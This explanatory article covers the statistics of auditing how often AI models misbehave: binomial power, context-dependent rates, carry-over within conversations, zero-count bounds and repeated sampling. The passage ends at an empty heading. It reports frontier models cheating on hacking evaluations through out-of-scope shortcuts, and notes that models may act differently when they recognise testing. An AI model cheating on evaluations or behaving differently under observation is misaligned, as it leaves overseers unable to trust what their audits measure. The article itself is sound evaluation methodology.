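# Statistical power of propensity audits: detecting behaviour rates that change with context

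## What a propensity audit measures

A propensity audit estimates how often an AI model shows a given behaviour when it could act otherwise. The behaviour might be deceiving a user, exceeding its instructions, or cheating on a task. The models are usually language models, which choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an honest answer on one run and a false one on the next. An auditor therefore samples many responses and counts how many show the behaviour. Chance affects the count, and statistical power is the probability that a test based on the count will detect a departure of a given size from what the auditor expected.

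The context of a response is everything the model receives before it responds: the prompt, the system instructions (standing orders from whoever deploys the model), any tools, and the earlier turns of the conversation, called its history. A model's overall rate of a behaviour in an audit can be close to what was expected even if the rate is much higher in some contexts than in others, or higher late in a conversation than early.

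### Propensity and capability

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model's capabilities roughly as the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. Measuring a propensity requires counting how often the behaviour occurs, because a single instance gives almost no information about its frequency, whereas a single clear success is strong evidence of a capability.

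Measurements of capability are a poor substitute for measurements of propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores models on their inclination towards dangerous actions, reports that those scores are largely independent of general capability. Regulation has begun to reflect the distinction. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI asks providers to examine propensities, as well as capabilities, as a source of risk. Developers find propensities awkward to test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a programming model, attributes this to the difficulty of building realistic benchmarks and contains only one propensity assessment, on honesty.

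The most formal attempt to put propensities on a scale borrows from psychometrics, the measurement of human abilities and traits. Psychometricians often model ability with a logistic curve. If θ is a test taker's ability, b the difficulty of an item and a the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that tendencies don't work this way, since a reckless investor and a paralysed one both do badly. Their "bilogistic" model gives each item an ideal band, from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂, and multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

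P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the curves get steeper as the band gets narrower, which keeps the probability near one half at the edges. If b₂ goes to infinity, the second curve has no effect and the formula becomes the ordinary capability model. Suppose a model that prefers red must pick the pot with more money. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. With $200 in the blue pot, it can still succeed with a much stronger preference. A language model assigns the bands using a written rubric. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed successes and failures most likely.

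To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts that pushed them, in graded steps, towards one end or the other of four scales. For most combinations of model and scale, the estimated θ correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or more, though one model barely moved on introversion (0.12). Adding propensity ratings to capability ratings also slightly improved predictions of which items a model would get right on benchmarks not used to train the predictor, by 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

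For auditing, the scale is perhaps less useful than a finding and a criticism that came with it. The finding is that a system prompt easily moved θ, which suggests that a propensity belongs to a model in a context and not to a model alone. The criticism is that a single propensity score, as used in current practice, is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark. The same criticism applies to an audit that reports a frequency, but the auditor needs only a definition of the behaviour and a way to recognise it, not a theory of the underlying trait.

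### How an audit proceeds

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an audit by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows the steps well. It concerns tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system.

The auditor first defines the behaviour and chooses the contexts. AISI defined cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. The contexts were the hacking tasks, and no prompt specifically asked for cheating. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue against the easier method of describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. An agent at work gets its information from many scattered emails, files and chat messages, and it can take many more actions than the two or three answers on a questionnaire. They concede that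 the evidence for a gap between answers and behaviour is still preliminary. Even in a realistic task, a model may act differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

Audits vary in how many runs they sample. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. Audits of live traffic can be much larger. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, describes classifiers running on a tenth of daily production traffic, about 8,000 agent runs.

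A person or a program then has to grade each response. The grader in the AISI audit was another language model, which read the full record of each run and labelled both the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. Since the grader may still miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

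The Next Web reported that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With 475 independent runs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could therefore easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 probably isn't. AISI found no correlation between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating.

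An expected rate to compare against can be hard to obtain. It might come from an earlier version of the model, a developer's claim, or a limit set in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more direct way to get one, which is to have the new model continue the openings of real conversations before release and count the misbehaviour. When this method was applied to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, rates often varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. An expected rate from one week's traffic may therefore be wrong for the next week's, even if the model is the same.

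### The statistical terms

The behaviour rate p(c) is the probability that a response to context c shows the behaviour. If a fraction w(c) of the responses in the audit are responses to context c, the aggregate rate is the weighted average Σ w(c)·p(c). The auditor sees only the observed share, the fraction of responses in the audit that show the behaviour, and uses it to estimate the aggregate rate.

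A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject, for instance that the aggregate rate is 2%. Suppose an auditor samples 100 independent responses and raises an alarm if five or more show the behaviour. If the true rate is 2%, two responses will show it on average, and the chance of five or more is 5.1%. This chance of raising an alarm when the null hypothesis is true is called the significance level. Auditors usually set it at 5%, or as close to 5% as a whole-number alarm threshold allows.

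If the true rate is 5%, the chance of five or more rises to 56%, which is the test's power against a shift of three percentage points. An audit of this size would therefore miss a rate two and a half times the expected one almost half the time. Power reaches the customary 80% only when the true rate is about 6.6%, so the minimum detectable shift, the smallest the audit would detect with that power, is about 4.6 points. A count below five is decent evidence that the rate is not 10%, but only weak evidence that it is 2%.

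### Three questions about a rate

In the example, each response had the same probability of showing the behaviour, and no response influenced another. An auditor who drops these assumptions can choose among three null hypotheses, and reports of a "measured rate" often don't make clear which one the evidence bears on.

- **Is the overall rate as expected?** The null hypothesis is that the aggregate rate equals some number, such as 2%.
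- **Is the rate the same in every context?** Here the null hypothesis is that p(c) has one value for all c, whatever that value is.
- **Does the rate depend on the history?** The null hypothesis is that, with the rest of the context held fixed, the probability of the behaviour at a given turn is the same whatever happened in earlier turns and however many there were.

A behaviour's average rate is largely independent of how much the rate varies across contexts. A model could show a behaviour at 4% in every context, which is twice the expected rate of 2%. It could also average 2% by showing the behaviour at 0% in most contexts and 40% in a few.

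Dependence on history is a special case of variation between contexts, because the history is part of the context. It deserves separate treatment because an auditor can choose prompts and system instructions in advance, but the model writes part of the history during the conversation. To study the effect of history, an auditor needs more than a list of graded responses: the records must also keep the turns in order and show which conversation each one came from.

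There is good evidence that rates vary with context. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) switched 12 features of the situation on and off across 11 test environments and 23 models. AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports over 600,000 runs. Giving the model an explicit goal, or implying that the humans' aims differed from its own, changed the rate of unsanctioned actions by a factor of roughly 1.5. In *PropensityBench*, scores were consistently higher in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) than in the other domains. The environments in both were artificial, so the variation in ordinary use could be quite different in size, though it seems unlikely to be zero.

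### A fair total from unfair tosses

Coin tossing is a cleaner example, with simple physics and a very large sample. According to a 2007 model by Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, people make a coin wobble slightly when they flip it, which keeps the starting side facing up for a little more than half of the flight. The coin should therefore land with that side up about 51% of the time.

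*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction with 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin in runs of about 100. They picked the starting side for the first toss in each run at random or by an algorithm, and started each later toss from the side that had just landed up. They filmed all the tosses.

Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.01%. This is 43 more than half, and chance alone would typically produce a deviation of about 300, so there was no sign of a bias towards heads. But the coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77%, which is 2,700 more than half and about nine times the typical deviation. A toss that began with heads up had a 50.77% chance of landing heads, and a toss that began with tails up had a 49.23% chance. The starting sides were close to evenly split, so the overall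 rate of heads averaged out to about 50%.

Most earlier experimenters could not have found this same-side bias in their data. John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times in the 1940s and counted 5,067 heads, but he did not record the starting sides. Even if he had, 10,000 tosses would have been too few to detect the bias reliably, because a bias of 0.77 percentage points comes to only 77 tosses, and the typical chance deviation is 50. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku did fix the starting sides, in 20,000 tosses each, but their combined results were ambiguous. Larwood always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads, which points to a same-side bias, while Ku always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails, which does not.

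The bias also differed between people. The observed share of same-side landings ranged from 48.7% for one person to 60.1% for another. After allowing for chance, Bartoš and colleagues estimate the standard deviation between people at 1.56 points, twice the average bias. Some of this variation seems to come from practice. The same-side share began at about 51.5% and fell as people kept tossing, and the four people with the most extreme results had each made fewer than 4,000 tosses. Leaving those four out lowers the overall share to 50.60% but does not remove the bias. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so they may have unconsciously steered the coin a little, although Bartoš and colleagues think this is unlikely.

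Each toss started from the result of the one before, so the same-side bias in this experiment was a slight dependence on history. The bias also differed between people, which corresponds to variation between contexts, and faded with practice, which corresponds to a rate that drifts over a long session. Despite these effects, the total number of heads was almost exactly what a fair coin would give.

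### One audit, three cases

To compare statistical tests, it helps to use the same audit for all of them. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 graded responses and expects 2% of them, or 200, to show the behaviour. These numbers are invented, though the sample size is close to that of the daily sample in *Wink*. Three versions of the model all have an aggregate rate of 2%, but they reach it in different ways.

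In the **trigger case**, one context in ten contains a trigger, a feature that raises the behaviour rate, such as a phrase in the system instructions or a particular tool. The rate is 11% in those contexts and 1% in the rest.

The **drift case** has 500 conversations of 20 turns each. The behaviour rate is 1% in turns 1 to 10 and 3% in turns 11 to 20. It depends only on the number of earlier turns, not on their content.

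In the **carry-over case**, the conversations are the same length, but the content of the history matters. If the behaviour occurred at the previous turn, the rate is 21.6%; if it did not, the rate is 1.6%. If the long-run rate is r, then a share r of turns follow an occurrence and a share 1 − r do not, so r = 0.216r + 0.016(1 − r). This gives 0.8r = 0.016, and r = 0.02. An opening turn has no previous turn, so we assume its rate is 2%, which keeps the average at 2% at every later turn.

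| Case | Part of the audit | Responses | Rate | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Contexts with the trigger | 1,000 | 11% | 110 |
| | All other contexts | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Drift | Turns 1 to 10 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| | Turns 11 to 20 | 5,000 | 3% | 150 |
| Carry-over | Opening turns | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| | Turns right after an occurrence | 190 | 21.6% | 41 |
| | All other later turns | 9,310 | 1.6% | 149 |

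The expected occurrences total 200 in each case. The 190 in the carry-over case is also an expected number, 2% of the 9,500 turns that have a predecessor. In a real audit, the actual number would vary from sample to sample.

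## What a total count can and cannot show

The simplest test of the 10,000 audited responses uses only the number that show the behaviour. If each response shows it with probability 2%, independently of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution with mean np = 200 and variance np(1 − p) = 196, so its standard deviation is 14. An auditor who wants a significance level of 5% raises an alarm when the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 200, so at 172 or fewer or at 228 or more. The actual chance of a false alarm is 4.9%.

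The trigger, drift and carry-over cases all have an average rate of 2%, so an alarm would be wrong as a statement about the average. It might still be useful if it went off more often when the rate varied. Whether it does depends on how the auditor collects the contexts and whether the responses influence one another.

### Contexts drawn afresh

Suppose the auditor draws a new context at random for every response, as when sampling unrelated requests from live traffic. Let Xᵢ be 1 if response i shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over the contexts that might come up gives

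P(Xᵢ = 1) = Σ w(c)·p(c) = p̄,

which is the aggregate rate. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 has no other properties, so p̄ fixes its whole distribution. The draws are independent and each response depends only on its own context, so the Xᵢ are independent as well. Their sum is therefore exactly binomial, with n trials and probability p̄, and the individual rates p(c) have dropped out of the calculation.

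If the auditor draws a context afresh for each response, the trigger case produces the same distribution of totals as a uniform rate of 2%, and the test raises an alarm 4.9% of the time in both. The same would be true if the contexts with the trigger had a rate of 20% and the others had none. A more sophisticated test of these outcomes wouldn't help, because the full ordered list of 10,000 zeros and ones also has the same distribution in each case. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs some information about which context produced which response.

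Variation in the rates adds no noise because, at a fixed average rate, more variance between contexts means an equal reduction in the chance variance within them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a larger population and splits the variance of a score into the variance of the expected score between questions and the average chance variance within a question. For a graded response, these are the variance of p(c) and the average of p(c)(1 − p(c)). In the trigger case they are 0.0009 and 0.0187, which add up to 0.0196, the variance of a single response when the rate is 2% in every context.

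### A fixed list of prompts

Many audits instead run a fixed list of prompts, so that chance plays no part in choosing the contexts. The prompts have rates p₁ to pₙ, and the total has what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution. For independent responses the variances add up:

Var(total) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = np̄ − Σ pᵢ²

The sum of squares Σ pᵢ² equals np̄² + Σ(pᵢ − p̄)², so

Var(total) = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

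The last term is never negative, so variation between prompts makes the total steadier. If the trigger case has exactly 1,000 prompts with the trigger, the term is 1,000 × 0.09² + 9,000 × 0.01² = 9, and the variance falls from 196 to 187. It falls because a fixed list removes a source of noise. When the auditor draws contexts afresh, the number with the trigger varies by chance, with a variance of 900. Each extra trigger context adds 0.1 to the expected total, so this variation contributes 900 × 0.1² = 9. With the fixed list, the test raises an alarm 4.4% of the time instead of 4.9%. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, point out that survey designers use the same effect when they sample separately from different communities.

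More extreme variation in the rate across prompts makes the total even steadier. If 500 prompts had a rate of 40% and the other 9,500 had a rate of zero, the variance would be 120 and the test would raise an alarm only 1.2% of the time. If a model always showed the behaviour on 200 prompts and never on the rest, the total would be exactly 200 in every audit.

These examples are instances of a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding, which Tang and Tang review. Among all sets of independent trials with the same expected total, equal rates give the most spread-out distribution of totals. Totals far from the mean are at least as likely under equal rates as under any others. So if the responses are independent, no set of rates averaging 2% can push the test's alarm rate above 4.9%.

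An auditor might try to exploit the steadiness by raising an alarm when the total is suspiciously close to 200. This barely helps. Tang and Tang quote a result by Werner Ehm that limits how far the distribution of the total can differ from the binomial. When the expected number of occurrences isn't tiny, the limit on the difference in the probability of any set of totals is roughly

Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (n·p̄(1 − p̄))

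For the trigger case this is 9/196, or 4.6 percentage points, so a test on the total at the 5% significance level has at most 9.6% power, whatever its alarm rule. For the drift case the limit is 0.5 percentage points. The rule of looking for totals near 200 would raise an alarm about 5.1% of the time in the trigger case.

The auditor could also repeat the whole audit on the same list of prompts and check whether the totals vary less than they would if every prompt had the same rate. Distinguishing a variance of 187 from one of 196 with 80% power would take about 5,600 audits, or 56 million responses. The auditor would need far fewer responses if they recorded the results separately for each prompt.

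### When one occurrence makes another more likely

The alarm rate stays low in these results because occurrences at different turns are independent. The carry-over case breaks this independence, because an occurrence raises the chance of another at the next turn by 20 percentage points, from 1.6% to 21.6%. The effect shrinks to a fifth of its size with each further turn, so it is 4 points at the second turn, and the correlation between two turns d apart in the same conversation is 0.2^d.

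Positive correlation adds to the variance of a sum. A single turn has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. For a conversation of 20 turns there are 19 pairs of neighbouring turns, 18 pairs two apart, and so on, so the variance of its count is

0.0196 × [20 + 2(19 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.2² + 17 × 0.2³ + …)] ≈ 0.576

If the 500 conversations are independent, the total has a variance of about 288 and a standard deviation of 17. The variance would be 196 if all responses were independent. *Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution* (Dekking and Kong, 2011) derives the general formula, which also covers conversations whose first turn has an unusual rate. In a very long conversation, the variance is the binomial value multiplied by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the correlation between neighbouring turns. This factor is 1.5 here.

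The alarm thresholds of 172 and 228 are now only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the test raises an alarm about 10.5% of the time.

| Version of the audit | Variance of the total | Standard deviation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate of 2% | 196 | 14.0 | 4.9% |
| Trigger case, contexts drawn afresh | 196 | 14.0 | 4.9% |
| Trigger case, fixed list | 187 | 13.7 | 4.4% |
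| Drift case | 195 | 14.0 | 4.9% |
| Carry-over case | 288 | 17.0 | 10.5% |

This 10.5% can hardly be called the power to detect carry-over, because an auditor would mistake the alarm for a change in the model's overall rate. An auditor who finds 230 occurrences will naturally conclude that the rate has gone up, and one who finds 170 will conclude that it has gone down, when it is still 2%. Stronger carry-over makes these misleading alarms more common. If the rate were 51% after an occurrence and 1% otherwise, which still averages 2%, the test would raise an alarm in 24% of audits.

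Factory inspectors ran into the same difficulty because standard plans for accepting or rejecting a batch treat the items as independent trials, but consecutive items from a production line tend to resemble each other. *Compound Poisson and signed compound Poisson approximations to the Markov binomial law* (2010) describes how statisticians revised the plans to allow for this.

An auditor can correct for this by counting the occurrences in each conversation and estimating the noise in the total from how much the 500 counts vary. Miller recommends this method, known as clustered standard errors, for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. On one reading-comprehension benchmark the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one (1.34 against 0.44), while on another it was 10% larger. Miller measured the threefold difference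 on groups of related questions, although *evalci* (2026), a software package for such comparisons, cites it as the effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. In the carry-over case, the clustered standard error is about 1.2 times the naive one. Using it brings the false-alarm rate back to roughly 5%, and the 10,000 responses are then equivalent to about 6,800 independent ones.

### What the total does establish

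Against a change in the average itself, the total is a good test. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the usual formula for testing whether a proportion equals p₀. To detect a true proportion p₁, the sample size must be at least

N = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The handbook has factory defects in mind, but the calculation is the same for misbehaviour. With N = 10,000 and p₀ = 2%, the smallest detectable rise is to 2.4% and the smallest detectable fall is to about 1.6%. With 1,000 responses the rate would have to reach roughly 3.4%, and with 100,000 only 2.13%. Allowing for carry-over of the strength in the example raises the 2.4% to 2.5%.

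Comparing two models takes more data than comparing one model with a fixed number, because both measured rates have sampling error. To detect a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,680 responses from each model. With the same power and test level, showing that a model with a 0.5% rate is below a fixed limit of 1% takes about 2,000 responses.

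If the responses are independent, a total of 200 also gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3% for the aggregate rate. This puts some limit on how common bad contexts can be. If the average is at most 2.3%, contexts with a rate of 50% or more can make up no more than 4.6% of the audit, since a larger share would push the average above 2.3%. But the total can't exclude the possibility that the model misbehaves every time in 2% of contexts, so the limit is of little use to an auditor worried about a rare phrase that reliably sets off a dangerous action.

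The average rate also depends on the mix of contexts in the audit. If the trigger appeared in three in ten contexts in deployment, instead of one in ten as in the audit, the rate for the model in the trigger case would be 0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 1% = 4%, up from 2%. The audit's total count cannot show this difference.

### When the count is zero

For serious misbehaviour, the auditor hopes to find no occurrences. If the true rate is p and the n responses are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an exact upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

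The rule comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when a published series reports no complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. The bound is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

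Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, including StrongREJECT (313 prompts), AdvBench (520) and a Chinese subset of SafetyBench (2,100). Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that might have an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can recompute the results from the binomial formula without the company's data. For example, if the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 313 prompts is 0.999³¹³ = 73.1%.

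| Responses | Clean if the true rate is 1% | Clean if it is 0.1% | Clean if it is 0.01% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | below 0.001% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.01% | 36.8% | 0.03% |

The figures agree with Kaur's. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts will probably pass a suite of 520, and it takes 2,995 prompts to bring its chance of passing below 5%. A clean run of 520 gives an upper bound of 0.57%, so the model could still give one harmful answer in every 174.

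The bound on the average rate for a fixed list of prompts remains valid when rates vary between prompts. The chance of a clean result is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), which for a given average is largest when the rates are equal. Dependence between responses is a bigger problem because it can bunch occurrences into fewer conversations, making a clean result more likely. Suppose the 520 responses came from 26 conversations of 20 turns, with the same correlation between neighbouring turns as in the carry-over case. A model with an average rate of 0.1% would then pass 66% of the time instead of 59%.

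Prompts written from a common template can have a similar effect. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is 0.1, the variance of the total is 3.4 times the binomial value, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting this effective number directly into the exact bound, which applies only to independent trials, and recommends modelling the dependence itself.

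Published results don't always make clear what was counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 document on its Claude 2 model, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses. If a prompt was counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be anything from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). Users probably care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

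There is also an argument against relying on the upper bound at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes a Bayesian view, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible rates (the prior) and updates it with the data. Two common priors meant to assume nothing give different answers after 0 in 520. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.19% and an upper bound of 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero and one, gives 0.10% and 0.37%. The paper recommends basing the prior on real knowledge and using the full updated distribution. It also warns that a deliberately cautious figure can do harm when used in a later calculation. An auditor who plans for a million responses and uses the 0.57% upper bound as the estimate will expect 5,700 incidents, three times the number implied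 by the same prior's average estimate.

The same problem arises in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use 3/n to classify the frequency of side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. A side effect not seen in the trials can then be given a higher official frequency than its true one, especially when the trials were small. The bound is the highest rate the trials could not rule out, so it seems a poor estimate of the actual rate.

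### A clean result and a single failure

Kaur's more surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. The argument compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is some number p, and that it is only half of p. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, says how much the result should change the odds between them. For a clean run of n prompts it is

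[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

and for exactly one failure in n it is

2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The factor of 2 appears because any given failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. The rest comes from the n − 1 prompts that produced nothing harmful. Recomputing both for 520 prompts gives these changes in the odds:

| Higher rate p | Lower rate p/2 | Effect of a clean result | Effect of exactly one failure |
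|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.2 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the higher rate |
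| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.95 times in favour of the higher rate |

Kaur calls the point where the two results change the odds equally the crossing rate. It is approximately ln 2/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts, and it falls as the suite gets larger. A clean result changes the odds more than a single failure does when the higher of the two rates is above the crossing rate, and less when it is below. If the harm is very rare, a clean run is likely under both hypotheses and so barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

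The arithmetic is right, but the headline needs qualification. At a rate of 1%, an auditor expects about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one is also good news, though less reassuring than finding none. As Kaur notes, one failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. The higher rate must therefore be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it. Within that narrow range, neither result changes the odds by more than a factor of about two.

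The result also depends on comparing p with half of p. If the safer hypothesis is instead a tenth of p, the crossing rate for 520 prompts rises to about 0.25%. At p = 0.1%, a single failure changes the odds by a factor of 6.3, while a clean result changes them by a factor of only 1.6. If the safer hypothesis is that the model never shows the behaviour, one genuine failure refutes it, but no number of clean runs can establish it. Kaur treats this last question separately, as one of capability, and says that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it, however rarely, while a clean run is hardly any evidence that it can't.

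An auditor certifying a model can use the same formula to find how many prompts are needed for a clean result to change the odds by a chosen factor. A tenfold shift towards the lower rate takes 458 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur suggests basing the factor on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence has to shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes about twice as many prompts as a tenfold shift.

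Kaur concludes that below some rate no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety. That rate is about 0.0014% if the benchmark is limited to 100,000 prompts and its result only has to change the odds by a factor of two. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. *Wink* graded about 8,000 coding-agent runs a day, and at that pace 100,000 would take less than two weeks. For ordinary misbehaviour in live traffic, the problem is probably less severe than Kaur's wording suggests, but it still applies to harms that are even rarer or are expensive to grade.

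A better search is a more effective way around the limit. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If one such campaign fails, the odds shift ninefold towards safety. The same shift would take about 4,400 individual prompts when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the expert types, because each attempt builds on the one before. These success rates are hypothetical, and measuring real ones would require reference models that the auditor knows to be safe or unsafe. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often gives no evidence of whether a model is safe.

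## Sampling each context repeatedly to detect hidden variation

If an auditor samples each context only once, the results look the same whether or not the rates vary. Two responses per context can reveal the variation. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains the idea with coins. Suppose someone flips each of many coins twice, and about a quarter of the coins give each of the four possible outcomes (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails). Half of all flips were heads, so the coins are fair on average. A coin with probability p of heads gives one head and one tail with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. If some coins favoured heads and others tails, matching pairs would outnumber mixed ones. They don't, so nearly all the coins must be close to fair, although two flips reveal very little about any one coin.

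A repeat is another independent response sampled from the same context. If the rate of misbehaviour in a context is p, two responses from that context both show it with probability p². The average of p² over all contexts equals the square of the average rate plus the variance of the rates, so double occurrences are more common when rates vary than they would be if every context had the average rate.

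Suppose the auditor divides the 10,000 responses among 5,000 contexts, sampling each twice. With a uniform rate of 2%, the expected number of contexts where both responses show the behaviour is 5,000 × 0.02² = 2. In the trigger case, the average of p² is 0.1 × 0.11² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0013, so the expected number is 6.5. If the auditor raises an alarm at six or more, the false-alarm rate is 1.7% and the power is 63%. Lowering the cut-off to five raises the power to 78% and the false-alarm rate to 5.3%.

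### What a few repeats can reveal

The k-th moment of the rates is the average of pᵏ over contexts, where p is the rate in a given context. Tian and colleagues show that t repeats per context give information only about the first t moments. This is because the chance that exactly s of t responses show the behaviour is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ, a polynomial of degree t in p, so its average over contexts depends only on the first t moments.

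To estimate the k-th moment, the auditor counts the ways to choose k responses from those in a context that show the behaviour, then divides by the ways to choose k from all t responses. The estimate is the average of this ratio over contexts. With two repeats and k = 2, it is the share of contexts in which both responses show the behaviour.

Very different sets of rates can share their first two moments. All three in this table have an average rate of 2%:

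| Rates | Expected doubles, 5,000 contexts sampled twice | Expected triples, 3,333 contexts sampled three times |
|---|---|---|
| 11% in a tenth of contexts, 1% in the rest (trigger case) | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| 6.5% in 31% of contexts, zero in the rest | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 100% in 0.09% of contexts, 1.9% in the rest | 6.5 | 3.1 |

The last row describes a model that always misbehaves in roughly one context in a thousand. This model is probably the most worrying of the three, but with two repeats per context, no analysis could distinguish it from the others, however many contexts the auditor sampled.

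Tian and colleagues also bound how accurately any method can recover the whole distribution of rates. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which the estimated rates would have to move to match the true ones. With t repeats per context, their method has an error of at most π/t plus a term that shrinks as the number of contexts grows. No method can do much better, because for any method there is some set of rates on which its expected error exceeds 1/(4t), which is 2.5 percentage points with ten repeats. The bounds allow for rates anywhere between zero and one, so they are less informative about rare behaviour. If the average rate is 2%, guessing that every context has a rate of 2% gives an error of at most 3.9 points.

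Using the observed share in each context as the estimate of its rate can make a uniform rate look varied. With ten repeats per context and a uniform rate of 2%, 82% of contexts would appear to have a rate of zero and 17% a rate of 10%. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that the error of this method is of order 1/√t, where t is the number of repeats per context, however many contexts there are. They recommend choosing the distribution of rates that makes the observed counts most likely. The error of that estimate is of order 1/t while t is no larger than about the logarithm of the number of contexts, and falls more slowly after that.

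### Tests of a single rate

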